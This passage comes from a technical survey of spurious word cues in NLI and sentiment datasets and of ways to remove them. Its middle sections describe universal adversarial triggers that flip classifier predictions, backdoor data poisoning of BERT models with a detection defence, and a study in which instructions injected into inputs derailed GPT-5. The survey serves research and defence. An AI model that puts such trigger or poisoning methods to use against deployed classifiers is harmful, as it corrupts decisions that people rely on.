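| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5% | −8.5 | −23.6 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0% | −20.6 | −33.7 |

Adding the text only to the prompt or only to the test examples made little difference, so most of the drop comes from having it in both. In another experiment, planting a sentence in one of eight examples was enough to cause a drop. The largest OPT model had the biggest drops in its family on SST-2, but on a set of product reviews the planted sentence affected it less than any of the smaller ones. The results therefore only partly support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. They also come from old models and planted cues, and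 they don't show whether a model uses the cues already in SST-2.

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested natural cues by deleting whole classes of words from NLI pairs. They used eight models, with no examples in the prompt for the main results, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept, where 100% means no loss and 0% means guessing. Without nouns, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which has weaker hypothesis cues. The eighth, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers, and kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

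MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorized it. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MultiNLI's usual style or with instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. Negation words appear in 39% of the contradictions written in the usual style and in none of those written to avoid the cues.

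| Model | Full text: usual style / cue-free | Kept without nouns: usual style / cue-free | Kept with only nouns and verbs: usual style / cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% / 97.3% | 72% / 47% | 49% / 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% / 98.0% | 75% / 57% | 50% / 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% / 94.6% | 73% / 54% | 59% / 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% / 98.0% | 54% / 45% | 50% / 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% / 94.6% | 60% / 51% | 56% / 69% |
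| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% / 96.6% | 53% / 49% | 46% / 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% / 93.2% | 52% / 37% | 42% / 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% / 93.9% | 50% / 42% | not tested |

Deleting the nouns leaves words such as "not" and "never", and every model did better on the usual-style pairs than on the others. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes those words, and all seven models then did worse on the usual-style pairs. If those pairs were simply easier, the models should have done better on them both times. The reversal suggests that the models use function words as cues.

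However, given the full text, the models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free pairs right, so they can usually classify pairs correctly without the cues. Deleting nouns shows what a model relies on when much of the evidence is missing. With the full text, accuracy on the two styles differed by only 1 to 5 points, and some of that difference may have other causes, such as the greater length of the cue-free hypotheses. The test used only 168 usual-style and 148 cue-free pairs, and one volunteer checked most of them.

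The evidence from MultiNLI itself is less consistent. For Qwen and the two OLMo models, deleting nouns reduced performance by 2.0 to 7.5 points less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on other pairs. For GPT-4o, the drop was 9.2 points larger on the pairs the classifier gets right.

Anyone repeating this kind of test should check whether the model has started to give one default answer. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI pairs. It seemed to keep 22% of its above-chance accuracy, but correcting for this preference raised the figure to 49%. A model can also do well on damaged text by using information about the subject learned in training. On a set of biomedical questions without useful word cues, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC with no evidence passage.

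### Exposure during pretraining

Language models learn from web text that may include the datasets themselves. To check for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word in each example and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. It was right for 14% of SST-2 examples and 29% of MultiNLI pairs, and no dataset stood out as memorised. They also searched a public collection of training text, close to the one used for OLMo 3, for exact 13-word matches. They found matches for 21% of MultiNLI's premises, but for only 18 of the 448 hypotheses long enough to check. Pairs whose premises appeared in the collection held up no better after deletions than the rest.

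They did not run these checks on SNLI. The 13-word search would not suit it well because most of its hypotheses are too short. Sentences such as "The man is sleeping" also occur in ordinary text, so finding one wouldn't show that a model had seen the dataset.

Exposure to SNLI could also affect a model that doesn't remember any test examples. If its pretraining text included SNLI's labeled training pairs, the model could have learned that "nobody" goes with contradiction and could apply this to new sentences. It can't have memorized the new Wikipedia pairs, but it could still apply the correlation to them. The cleanest way to separate memorization from this kind of learning would be to train otherwise identical models with and without SNLI in their pretraining text.

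## How word cues are used to attack classifiers

If a classifier relies on a word cue, anyone who knows the cue can change its predictions by adding the word. A *universal trigger* is a fixed word or short string that pushes a classifier toward one label when added to any input. Most attacks on text classifiers need a new change for each text, but a universal trigger only has to be found once, and people without access to the model can then use it. Triggers also help diagnose classifiers, because a word that works on nearly every input suggests that the model associates it with a label regardless of context.

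### Why word counts can supply a trigger

Suppose a classifier multiplies the label shares of individual words, as in the earlier calculation for weak cues, and is 95% sure that a pair is an entailment, with 2.5% on each of the other two labels. About 99.5% of SNLI pairs with "nobody" are contradictions, which leaves about 0.25% for each of the other labels. Adding "nobody" therefore multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by 0.995/0.0025, or 398, and raises the probability of contradiction from 2.5% to 91%. Adding "sleeping", which has a contradiction share of 84%, multiplies the odds by only 10.5 and raises the probability to 21%.

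Neural networks don't follow this formula, but learning the same associations lowers their training loss. An attacker with the training data can therefore find likely triggers without access to the model, by counting how often words appear with each label. SNLI and SST-2 are both public. Models trained on the same data also tend to learn the same cues, so a trigger found on one often works on another.

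### One added word in SNLI

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers using gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the model's loss. For SNLI, they added a single word to the start of each hypothesis. The search used two of the models that Gururangan and colleagues had tested, ESIM and DAM. It did not use a third model, a DAM with context-dependent word representations called ELMo.

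| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DAM | DAM with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.1% | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

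To see whether the triggers matched the dataset's cues, Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's hypothesis words by their PMI with each label. All ten triggers they list for contradiction were in the top 3% for that label, and eight of ten for neutral were in the top 2%. The match was weaker for entailment, where only five of ten were in the top 5% and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd percentile.

Words with high PMI for the contradiction label also work as triggers, without any search. DAM's accuracy on entailment examples fell from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked".

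The result for "no" is hard to interpret, because adding it to "Men are playing a sport" creates a real contradiction. "Nobody" has a similar problem. "Tv" caused the largest drop of the three and is better evidence of a shortcut, since "tv Men are playing a sport" is clumsy but doesn't negate anything.

Contradictions were much harder to flip. The five best triggers lowered accuracy on them by an average of 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with word overlap, which a fixed word can't increase for every premise. Many contradictions also contain strong cues of their own, which a trigger would have to outweigh.

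### Finding triggers without the training data

An attacker may have a trained model but not its data. For this case, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, generated artificial texts that the model confidently assigned to each label. They called these texts *class impressions* and used them instead of real examples to search for triggers. The table compares the resulting triggers with ones found using real data. The SST model was a recurrent network and the SNLI model was ESIM.

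| Correct label | Accuracy without trigger | Trigger found with real data | Trigger found without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST positive | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| SST negative | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| SNLI entailment | 91% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| SNLI neutral | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| SNLI contradiction | 79% | 64% | 66% |

For SNLI entailments, both searches found the trigger "nobody". Impressions made from hypotheses alone also produced strong triggers, including "cats" and "zebras", each of which cut accuracy on entailments to below 1%.

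Singla and colleagues then compared the words in the class impressions with the dataset's statistics. They first calculated each word's entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the word is known:

H(label | word) = −Σ p(label | word) × log₂ p(label | word)

Entropy is zero for a word that always appears with the same label. For a word unrelated to the label, it is 1 bit with two equally common labels and 1.58 bits with three. Based on the shares given earlier, "nobody" has an entropy of about 0.05 bits and "sleeping" about 0.8. In both datasets, the words in the class impressions had lower average entropy than 350 words chosen at random.

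Since entropy doesn't show which label a word is associated with, they also ranked the words by PMI. "Dull" and "worst" were at the 99.99th percentile for negative reviews, and "naked", "sleeping" and "tv" were at or just below that level for contradictions. These are selected examples, though. Across all the impression words, the average percentile was 74 to 78 for SST's two labels and 68 to 71 for SNLI's three, compared with about 50 for random words. The impression words therefore tend to be stronger cues than random words, but many of them are not strong cues.

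In a final test on SNLI, they added words from one label's impressions to real examples of another. Words from the contradiction impressions, such as "nap" and "olives", cut accuracy on entailments from 91% to between 2% and 9%. Words from the entailment impressions only lowered accuracy on contradictions from 79% to about 70%. (The paper's text describes the first result the other way round, but 91% is the model's starting accuracy on entailments.)

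### When the added word changes the sentiment

If someone adds "terrible" to a favourable review in SST, a classifier that changes its answer isn't necessarily wrong, because the new text may be less favourable. Singla and colleagues left SST out of their final test for this reason.

For their main SST attack, they tried to avoid the problem by excluding words in a published sentiment list from the search. The filter evidently missed some sentiment words, because the trigger that cut accuracy on positive reviews to 9.6% was "useless endurance useless". A review that begins this way and then praises the film is at best mixed. The 84-point drop therefore reflects both reasonable responses to a changed text and excessive reliance on single words, and the experiment can't separate the two.

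Wallace and colleagues used the same kind of filter on SST with more success. Their trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered a recurrent network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered it on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. None of these words expresses an opinion, so the correct labels should stay the same. "Fiennes" is an actor's surname and may be a cue like "spielberg", but their PMI comparison didn't cover SST.

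Simple word counts can also be used to find effective triggers on SST, though the results are just as hard to interpret. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, removed stop words and common film words, then took the three most frequent remaining words in each class. Adding "bad", "much" and "characters" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%, while a trigger found with gradients cut it to 8.6%. But repeating "bad" three times worked just as well as using all three words, so "much" and "characters" may have contributed little.

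The problem also occurs in fact checking. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that the strongest triggers for a fact-checking model were often negations such as "not" and "nowhere", which changed the claim's meaning so that the model's new answer was correct. A fair test would have people label the altered texts and count only the ones whose correct label stayed the same.

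### Counted words against optimised triggers

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, compared counting with optimisation in attacks on a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online terms of service. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on expert-labelled clauses, about 90% of which were fair. They then inserted eight words into unfair clauses to make the model label those clauses fair.

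| How the eight words were chosen | Accuracy on unfair clauses |
|---|---|
| No words added | 80% |
| Highest PMI with "fair" | about 76% |
| Highest local mutual information with "fair" | about 60% |
| Optimised using the model's gradients | 13% to 23% |

Local mutual information selected common words such as "information", "payment" and "provide", while PMI selected rarer ones, including "berlin" and "android". PMI is a poor guide here because fair clauses are so common that even a word found only in them has a PMI of just log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Local mutual information favours words that the model saw often enough in training to learn from.

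Choosing words by counting was much less effective than choosing them by optimisation, but it required only the training data. Xu and colleagues conclude that leaked training data could help an attacker. The study did not test random words, but the small effect of the PMI words suggests that inserting eight unrelated words does little harm by itself.

### Cues planted on purpose

Attackers who can alter the training data can create a cue rather than find an existing one. In *data poisoning*, they add a chosen word or pattern to some training texts and give those texts the same label. The model learns to associate the word or pattern with that label but behaves normally on texts without it, so the ordinary test set won't reveal the problem.

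*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats backdoor poisoning as an extreme case of a word cue and uses the z-statistic to detect it. The researchers calculated a z-score for every word, using the label's overall share as the expected value, and removed all training examples containing a word whose score was at least 18 standard deviations from the average. A second version did the same for grammatical structures.

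The test used GLUE's version of SST-2, with 20% of the training examples poisoned to favour the negative label. The table shows how often a BERT model then gave the attacker's label to test texts containing the planted pattern. The defence combined the word and grammar filters.

| Planted pattern | No defence | After filtering | Model trained on clean data | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
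| Rare words | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 16.7% |
| A fixed sentence | 100% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 25.3% |
| A fixed grammatical structure | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% | 26.5% |

A model trained on clean data also misclassifies some of these texts, so the target for filtering is that model's error rate on them, not zero. Filtering nearly reached that rate for the two patterns made of fixed words, and accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 92%. For the rare words, the word filter alone found every poisoned example without discarding any clean ones.

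The grammatical structure was harder to remove because it had no fixed words. When 1% of the examples were poisoned, the word filter missed 17% of the poisoned examples, and the attack still succeeded 38% of the time, down from 76%. In a separate dataset of news articles, the combined filter caught about 93% of the examples poisoned with a grammatical structure, but the attack still worked almost every time.

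A single planted word can also be too rare for the test to detect. Eshuijs and colleagues found that an actor's name affected predictions even when it appeared in 0.1% of training reviews, 80% of which had the same label. In a set of 25,000 reviews, that would be 25 occurrences and a z of 3, which many ordinary words exceed. The z-statistic also doesn't distinguish planted cues from natural ones. He and colleagues could set such a high cutoff because their attacks produced far larger scores than normal vocabulary.

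### Newer models

Most of the models in the trigger experiments were small networks from before 2022, trained on the dataset under attack. Poisoning also works on larger fine-tuned models. When He and colleagues planted the grammatical structure in SST-2 and trained four BERT and RoBERTa models on the poisoned data, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time on each model without a defence.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger fine-tuned models were not always more robust to other attacks. Among classifiers based on Qwen2.5, a family of language models, size seemed to help on IMDB film reviews but not on spam detection.

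Older triggers may transfer poorly to prompted models. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) tested Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model that scored 91% on SST-2 without examples in the prompt. A trigger found with Wallace and colleagues' method left its accuracy unchanged, but one found with a newer method lowered it by 17 points. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy started at 76%, and the newer trigger lowered it by 30 points. The comparison may be unfair to the older method, because each trigger had to work on five tasks at once. The newer triggers were also meaningless strings, so these results provide little evidence about word cues.

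Larger prompted models have a different weakness, since they may treat part of the input as an instruction. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tested this by adding instructions to texts for sentiment classification. Accuracy fell from 93% to 47.5% for GPT-5, but only from 90.5% to 85% for the older GPT-4o. Universal triggers also remain a practical problem. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports that one fixed string per dataset changed a commercial decision model's answer on 43% of new documents.

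None of these experiments tests whether a current language model would call an entailment a contradiction because of an added "nobody" or "tv". The closest evidence comes from new NLI pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built in 2026. When nouns were deleted from the pairs written in MultiNLI's usual style, all eight language models lost less accuracy on the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on the rest. The difference was 11 to 28 points and was statistically reliable for seven of the models. But deleting nouns removes much of the other evidence a model could use, whereas adding a trigger leaves the original sentence intact.

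## Removing cues from the data

If "nobody" were equally common under all three labels, a model would gain nothing from associating the word with contradiction. Several research groups have therefore tried to make single words less predictive of the label by deleting, reweighting, or editing examples, or by collecting new ones. Each approach can weaken word cues, but a model trained on the resulting data may still rely on them.

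### Filtering out easy examples

The simplest way to filter is to train a hypothesis-only classifier and drop every training example it labels correctly. *HypoNLI* (2020) explores a similar method, down-sampling, which removes examples whose wording makes the label easy to predict. Gururangan and colleagues warned that filtering can replace one cue with another. For example, "no" occurs mostly in contradictions. If the filter removes those contradictions, most of the remaining uses are in neutral and entailment pairs, and "no" becomes a cue that the label is *not* contradiction.

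The labels for "nobody" are hard to balance by deletion alone. The word appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs, so bringing the contradiction share down to one third would mean keeping just six or seven of the contradictions. That would leave about 20 pairs with "nobody" in a set of 550,000. Gardner and colleagues also warn that if a word nearly always goes with one label, removing the bias can amount to removing the word.

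Easy examples can also be useful. A pair in which "dog" becomes "animal" teaches a model that a dog is an animal, even though "animal" is a cue for entailment. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the individual examples are correct and only their proportions are skewed, so they suggest balancing the cues across labels instead of eliminating them.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, remove examples in small batches. Their method, AFLite, has four steps:

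1. Train a RoBERTa model on a random 10% of the data, then use it to represent every other example as a list of numbers.
2. Split those examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and test it on the other.
3. Score each example by how often the classifiers predicted its label correctly when it was in the test part.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples and repeat.

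Recalculating the scores after each batch should limit reverse cues. If "no" starts to indicate that the label isn't contradiction, those examples will also be easy for the classifiers to label, and the filter will remove some of them.

AFLite cut SNLI from about 550,000 training pairs to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues tested models trained on the filtered data on HANS, a set of NLI pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The table shows accuracy on the pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, so a model that predicts entailment whenever the words overlap gets them wrong.

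| Training data | Same words, any order | Unbroken sequence from the premise | Complete grammatical unit of the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 pairs | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 pairs | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The gains are large, although the last score for the filtered data varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. But HANS tests the overlap cue, not words such as "nobody". On more general tests, the filtered data made little consistent difference, with changes ranging from a gain of 2.1 points to a loss of 2.7 compared with the full training set.

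RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary SNLI to 62% on a filtered version. Le Bras and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual scores are inflated. Part of the drop must come from how the examples were selected, since the filter kept those that were hardest to classify from RoBERTa's own representations.

### Keeping examples that a model finds ambiguous

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, choose examples by how a model's predictions change during training. After each of the *E* passes through the data, they record the probability *pₑ* that the model gives to the correct label. They then calculate two numbers for each example:

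confidence = (1/*E*) Σ *pₑ*

variability = √[(1/*E*) Σ (*pₑ* − confidence)²]

An example with high confidence and low variability is easy to learn. One with low confidence and low variability is hard to learn and is often mislabeled. Examples with high variability are called *ambiguous*, which here means only that the model's predictions for them keep changing during training.

Researchers trained RoBERTa on different thirds of SNLI and tested it on SNLI and on NLI Diagnostics, a separate set of sentence pairs covering many linguistic phenomena. The scores are from the best of three runs.

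| Training data | SNLI test set | NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% |
| Hardest third to learn | 91.8% | 62.0% |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% |

Two thirds of SNLI therefore added nothing to accuracy on either test. But a model needs some easy examples. On WinoGrande, a dataset of commonsense questions, training failed completely when Swayamdipta and colleagues used only the most ambiguous examples and these made up less than 25% of the data. Replacing a few of them with easy examples fixed the problem but somewhat lowered accuracy on the outside test.

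Gardner and colleagues balanced the labels in SNLI's ambiguous examples, then counted the words in those examples and in a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous examples had far fewer words above the significance curve. The difference included common words with weak associations as well as extreme cues such as "nobody".

*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a model learns the usual label for a cue early and takes longer to learn the exceptions, so its confidence in the exceptions changes a lot during training. Selecting ambiguous examples, meaning those where confidence changes most, would then weaken the cues by raising the share of exceptions, without anyone having to list the cues. Weaker cues may explain the better score on NLI Diagnostics, but the ambiguous examples probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

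### Filtering generated examples

Filtering shrinks a dataset, but a language model can write new examples to replace the ones removed. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* trained GPT-2 on SNLI to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. A separate NLI model then discarded examples whose labels looked wrong.

The next step, *z-filtering*, builds a new dataset batch by batch. Before each batch, the program calculates z-statistics for the examples it has accepted so far and lists the features (such as words, word pairs and hypothesis length) most strongly associated with each label. It then rejects any new example that has a feature listed for its own label.

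At first, z-filtering rejected about 85% of the generated examples because GPT-2 had learned SNLI's cues. Adding its unfiltered output to SNLI would have made the cues stronger. The researchers therefore trained GPT-2 further, rewarding it for examples that passed the filter and penalising the words that had caused others to fail. They combined the new output with SNLI in three ways and trained BERT on each version.

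| Training data | Examples | SNLI test set | SNLI hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,367 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| All of SNLI, plus generated examples that don't add to its cues | 1,142,475 | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| SNLI and generated examples, filtered separately | 933,085 | 88.1% | 82.8% |
| Filtered SNLI, plus generated examples that don't add to its cues | 927,906 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

Filtering SNLI itself raised accuracy on the hard subset by 2.5 points but lowered overall accuracy by 2.4 points. The easy subset makes up about 67% of the test set, so accuracy there must have fallen from about 95% to 91%. A model that relies less on cues would be expected to do worse on easy examples, where the cues usually point to the right answer. Keeping all of SNLI avoided the loss but gave a smaller gain on the hard subset.

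Larger models benefited less from the new data. The average gain across five difficult test sets was 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base, 1.2 for RoBERTa-large and 1.1 for ALBERT-xxlarge. On HANS, the filtered version of SNLI raised RoBERTa-base's score from 65.3% to 66.9%, which is within the variation between runs.

### Reweighting

Instead of deleting examples, one can change how much each counts towards the training loss. Serrano and colleagues looked for a set of weights that would balance thousands of words at once. For every word and every label, they wanted:

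(weight of examples with the word and the label) / (weight of all examples with the word) = 1/3

They included all 3,866 words that occurred in at least 100 SNLI pairs, except "recess", which never occurred with one of the labels. No set of weights can satisfy every equation exactly, so a program searched for the weights that came closest. The average distance from one third was 0.057 before weighting and 0.040 after. The improvement was often much larger for the strongest cues. On MultiNLI, where the words were already fairly balanced, the method failed and the average distance rose from 0.022 to 0.084.

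Serrano and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the reweighted SNLI. To check for bias, they took 137 strong cues and compared the model's accuracy on test examples with each cue's usual label to its accuracy on those with an unusual label. With the original weights, the probability of a gap as large as the observed one arising by chance was at most 2.2 × 10⁻²³. With the new weights, it was about 10⁻¹⁴, which is weaker but still overwhelming evidence of bias.

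These probabilities don't show how large the gap was, or how much of it came from harder examples. Pretraining doesn't explain the gap, though, because Serrano and colleagues also trained small recurrent networks from scratch and found strong evidence of bias with either set of weights.

They offer several possible explanations. Some of the exceptions may be poor examples. "Favorite", for instance, is a cue for neutral because a photo caption rarely reveals what someone likes best, so a pair that uses it with another label may be questionable. The exceptions also lack variety. To balance "nobody" on its own, each of the 13 exceptions would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. A model could memorise those 13 sentences without learning anything general about the word.

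Reweighting also strengthened other cues. In a random sample of 200 word pairs, the average distance between a pair's label shares and the overall shares rose from 0.059 to 0.122. When an exception gets a large weight, all its word pairs get that weight too and become associated with its label. The model can then use the pairs to recover much of the label information that single words used to provide.

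### Up-sampling

Up-sampling has nearly the same effect as reweighting, but it repeats examples instead of giving them more weight. Chen applied it to ten of SNLI's strongest cues. The program copied random examples that paired a cue with one of its less common labels. It worked through the ten words in turn and recalculated the targets each time, because a copied sentence may contain several cues. After ten rounds, the ten words were close to balanced, and the training set had grown from 550,152 rows to 597,580, an increase of 8.6% (the paper gives 7.5%).

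The highest z-statistic in the data fell from 80, for "sleeping", to 58, for "control". "Control" isn't one of SNLI's well-known cues, so the copying may have created its correlation with a label. For example, if "nobody" was one of the ten words, balancing it would have taken about 4,700 extra copies of 13 pairs, and each copy would also have added to the counts for every other word in the pair.

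An ELECTRA-small model trained on the new data scored 89.7% on the test set, compared with 89.1% before. That difference could be due to chance. The effect on individual words is more informative:

| Word | Usual label, before → after | Other labels, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 98% → 97% | 85% → 89% |
| outdoors | 98% → 91% | 83% → 91% |
| alone | 100% → 100% | 85% → 92% |
| friends | 96% → 96% | 71% → 75% |
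| asleep | 100% → 97% | 75% → 75% |
| swimming | 99% → 97% | 85% → 85% |

Across the nine words in Chen's results, the average gap between the usual label and the others shrank from about 13 points to 9. The copying therefore seems to have weakened the shortcuts without removing them, although each figure for the other labels is based on few examples.

### How often an edit should change the label

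Editing can supply new text, which reweighting and copying can't. An editor takes an existing example, makes a small change and labels the result. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this removes word cues from the edited examples. Their result depends on *edit sensitivity*, the probability *s* that an edit changes the label, given that the edited text contains a particular word.

Suppose that a word has a share *p* of positive examples, that the edits leave the word in place, and that they reverse the label with probability *s* regardless of what the label was. The edited examples are positive if the original was positive and kept its label, or was negative and changed it:

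new share = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

At *s* = ½, the new share is 50% whatever the value of *p*.

| Edits that change the label | New share for a word that started at 90% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 43% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% |

Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version, in which edits can also add or remove words. With two labels, single words carry no information about the label in the edited data only if the original data were unbiased, every edit flips every word (adding all absent words and removing all present ones), or edits change the label half the time. Only the last option is practical, because unbiased data need no repair and flipping every word would produce nonsense. With NLI's three labels, the same reasoning implies that edits should change the label two thirds of the time, with the changes split evenly between the other two labels.

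The proof assumes that the words in a text, the chance of editing each one and the chance of a new label are all independent. Gardner and colleagues say that human editors can't meet this assumption, and that edits that violate it can add bias to balanced data. They recommend treating the half-and-half rule as a guideline and checking the word counts as the edits come in.

Edit sensitivity helps explain why most of the cues disappeared from the edited BoolQ questions but not from the edited IMDB reviews. The median edit sensitivity of a word was 0.43 in BoolQ, close to the target, and 1.00 in IMDB.

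The simple formula predicts reversed cues for IMDB, but the cues stayed the same because the editors changed the cue words along with the labels. To balance opinion words in SST-2, editors would have to keep the words and change their context. Names are easier to balance because editors have little reason to change them. If every edit reverses the label and keeps "Spielberg", the name will appear equally often with each label in the combined data.

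### Counterfactuals written by language models

Human editing is expensive, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* used the language model GPT-5 mini to edit SNLI training pairs containing any of 20 strong word-pair cues. The model edited each premise to change the label and left the hypothesis alone. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for example, it moved the boys' trampoline indoors. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had to approve each edit. This produced 14,631 new training pairs.

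Because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes, a hypothesis-only classifier can't label both versions correctly. In a validation set of 468 originals and their edited versions, the share of examples containing "nobody is" that were labeled contradiction fell from 100% to 50%.

The paper calls 50% chance level, but chance with three labels should be a third. Edited contradictions all became entailments, edited entailments all became contradictions, and edited neutral pairs became one or the other. No edit produced a neutral pair, so only a sixth of the new set was neutral. A classifier can therefore still rule out neutral when it sees "Nobody is" or any sign that a language model has edited the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 49.3%, compared with 41.7% for always choosing the most common label.

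The study started with an ELECTRA-small model already trained on SNLI and trained it further in two ways. One used only the originals and their edited versions, while the other mixed these with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, randomly sampled again for each pass through the data. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model labeled both an original and its edited version correctly.

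| Further training | Ordinary SNLI | Original and edited pairs | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Originals and edits only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Mixed with ordinary SNLI | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary examples kept the whole gain and reduced the drop from 5.3 points to 1.0. But the same procedure produced both the training and validation edits, so the model may have partly learned what GPT-5 mini's edits look like. Testing on human edits or the hard subset would show how much of the improvement carries over.

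### Collecting new examples

A new dataset can avoid SNLI's cues if the annotation task discourages them, but two earlier attempts had disappointing results. Bowman and colleagues collected edited sentences, which had weaker cues but were less useful for other tasks. Vania and colleagues had workers label sentence pairs matched by software. For the same amount of annotator time, these pairs were no better than pairs with hypotheses written in the usual way, either for NLI or for other tasks.

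In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave workers a short passage and a target label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. At least two people had to confirm the intended label before an example counted as a success. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process. The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples, and the test sets contain only confirmed model errors.

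This procedure makes known cues useless to the writers, because a contradiction with "nobody" won't fool a model that already associates the word with contradiction. When Nie and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds of the new dataset, ANLI, no better than guessing. It did better when they trained it on ANLI itself, so the writers had left some new cues.

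Liu and colleagues built WANLI by having a language model write examples and people label them. They started with MultiNLI examples that a RoBERTa model found ambiguous and grouped each with four others that seemed to need similar reasoning. GPT-3 wrote new examples in the style of each group, and a filter kept the half that looked most ambiguous. Two workers then labelled each example and could revise it. WANLI has 107,885 examples, only 3.5% of which were revised. In early trials, workers who revised more freely often brought back the familiar cues.

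| Dataset | Classifier | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 71.8% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 62.0% |
| ANLI, round 1 | RoBERTa | 51.0% |
| ANLI, round 2 | RoBERTa | 42.6% |
| ANLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | 41.5% |
| MultiNLI, reduced to WANLI's size | fastText | 49.6% |
| WANLI | fastText | 41.6% |

Guessing would score about 33% on each, and the RoBERTa and fastText scores aren't directly comparable.

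A RoBERTa model trained on ANLI with both premise and hypothesis scored 43.3% in round 2 and 43.0% in round 3, barely more than a version given only the hypothesis. The remaining cues could therefore explain nearly all of its accuracy on those rounds. Adding ANLI to a large mix of other NLI data raised accuracy on SNLI's hard subset only from 84.5% to 84.7%, although accuracy on a numerical reasoning test rose from 62.1% to 80.6%. Liu and colleagues object that ANLI's examples depend on the model the writers were trying to fool, and that an estimated 58% require outside knowledge.

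In WANLI, "not" and "no" still correlate with labels, as do less obvious words such as "second" and "was". A premise-only classifier scored 42.9%, slightly more than the hypothesis-only one. Unlike MultiNLI's premises, WANLI's can carry cues, because GPT-3 wrote a new premise for each hypothesis. WANLI's cues are far weaker than those in the data that Proebsting and Poliak collected by giving language models SNLI's instructions. One likely reason is that people chose WANLI's labels after GPT-3 had written the text.

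RoBERTa also did better on all eight outside test sets when trained on WANLI than on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. On HANS, its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3%. Adding z-filtered generated examples to MultiNLI raised the HANS score only to 80.5% and lowered the score on NLI Diagnostics from 68.5% to 66.4%. Liu and colleagues didn't test each part of their procedure separately, so it isn't clear whether the gains came from weaker cues, more varied reasoning or harder examples.

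### The limits of balancing

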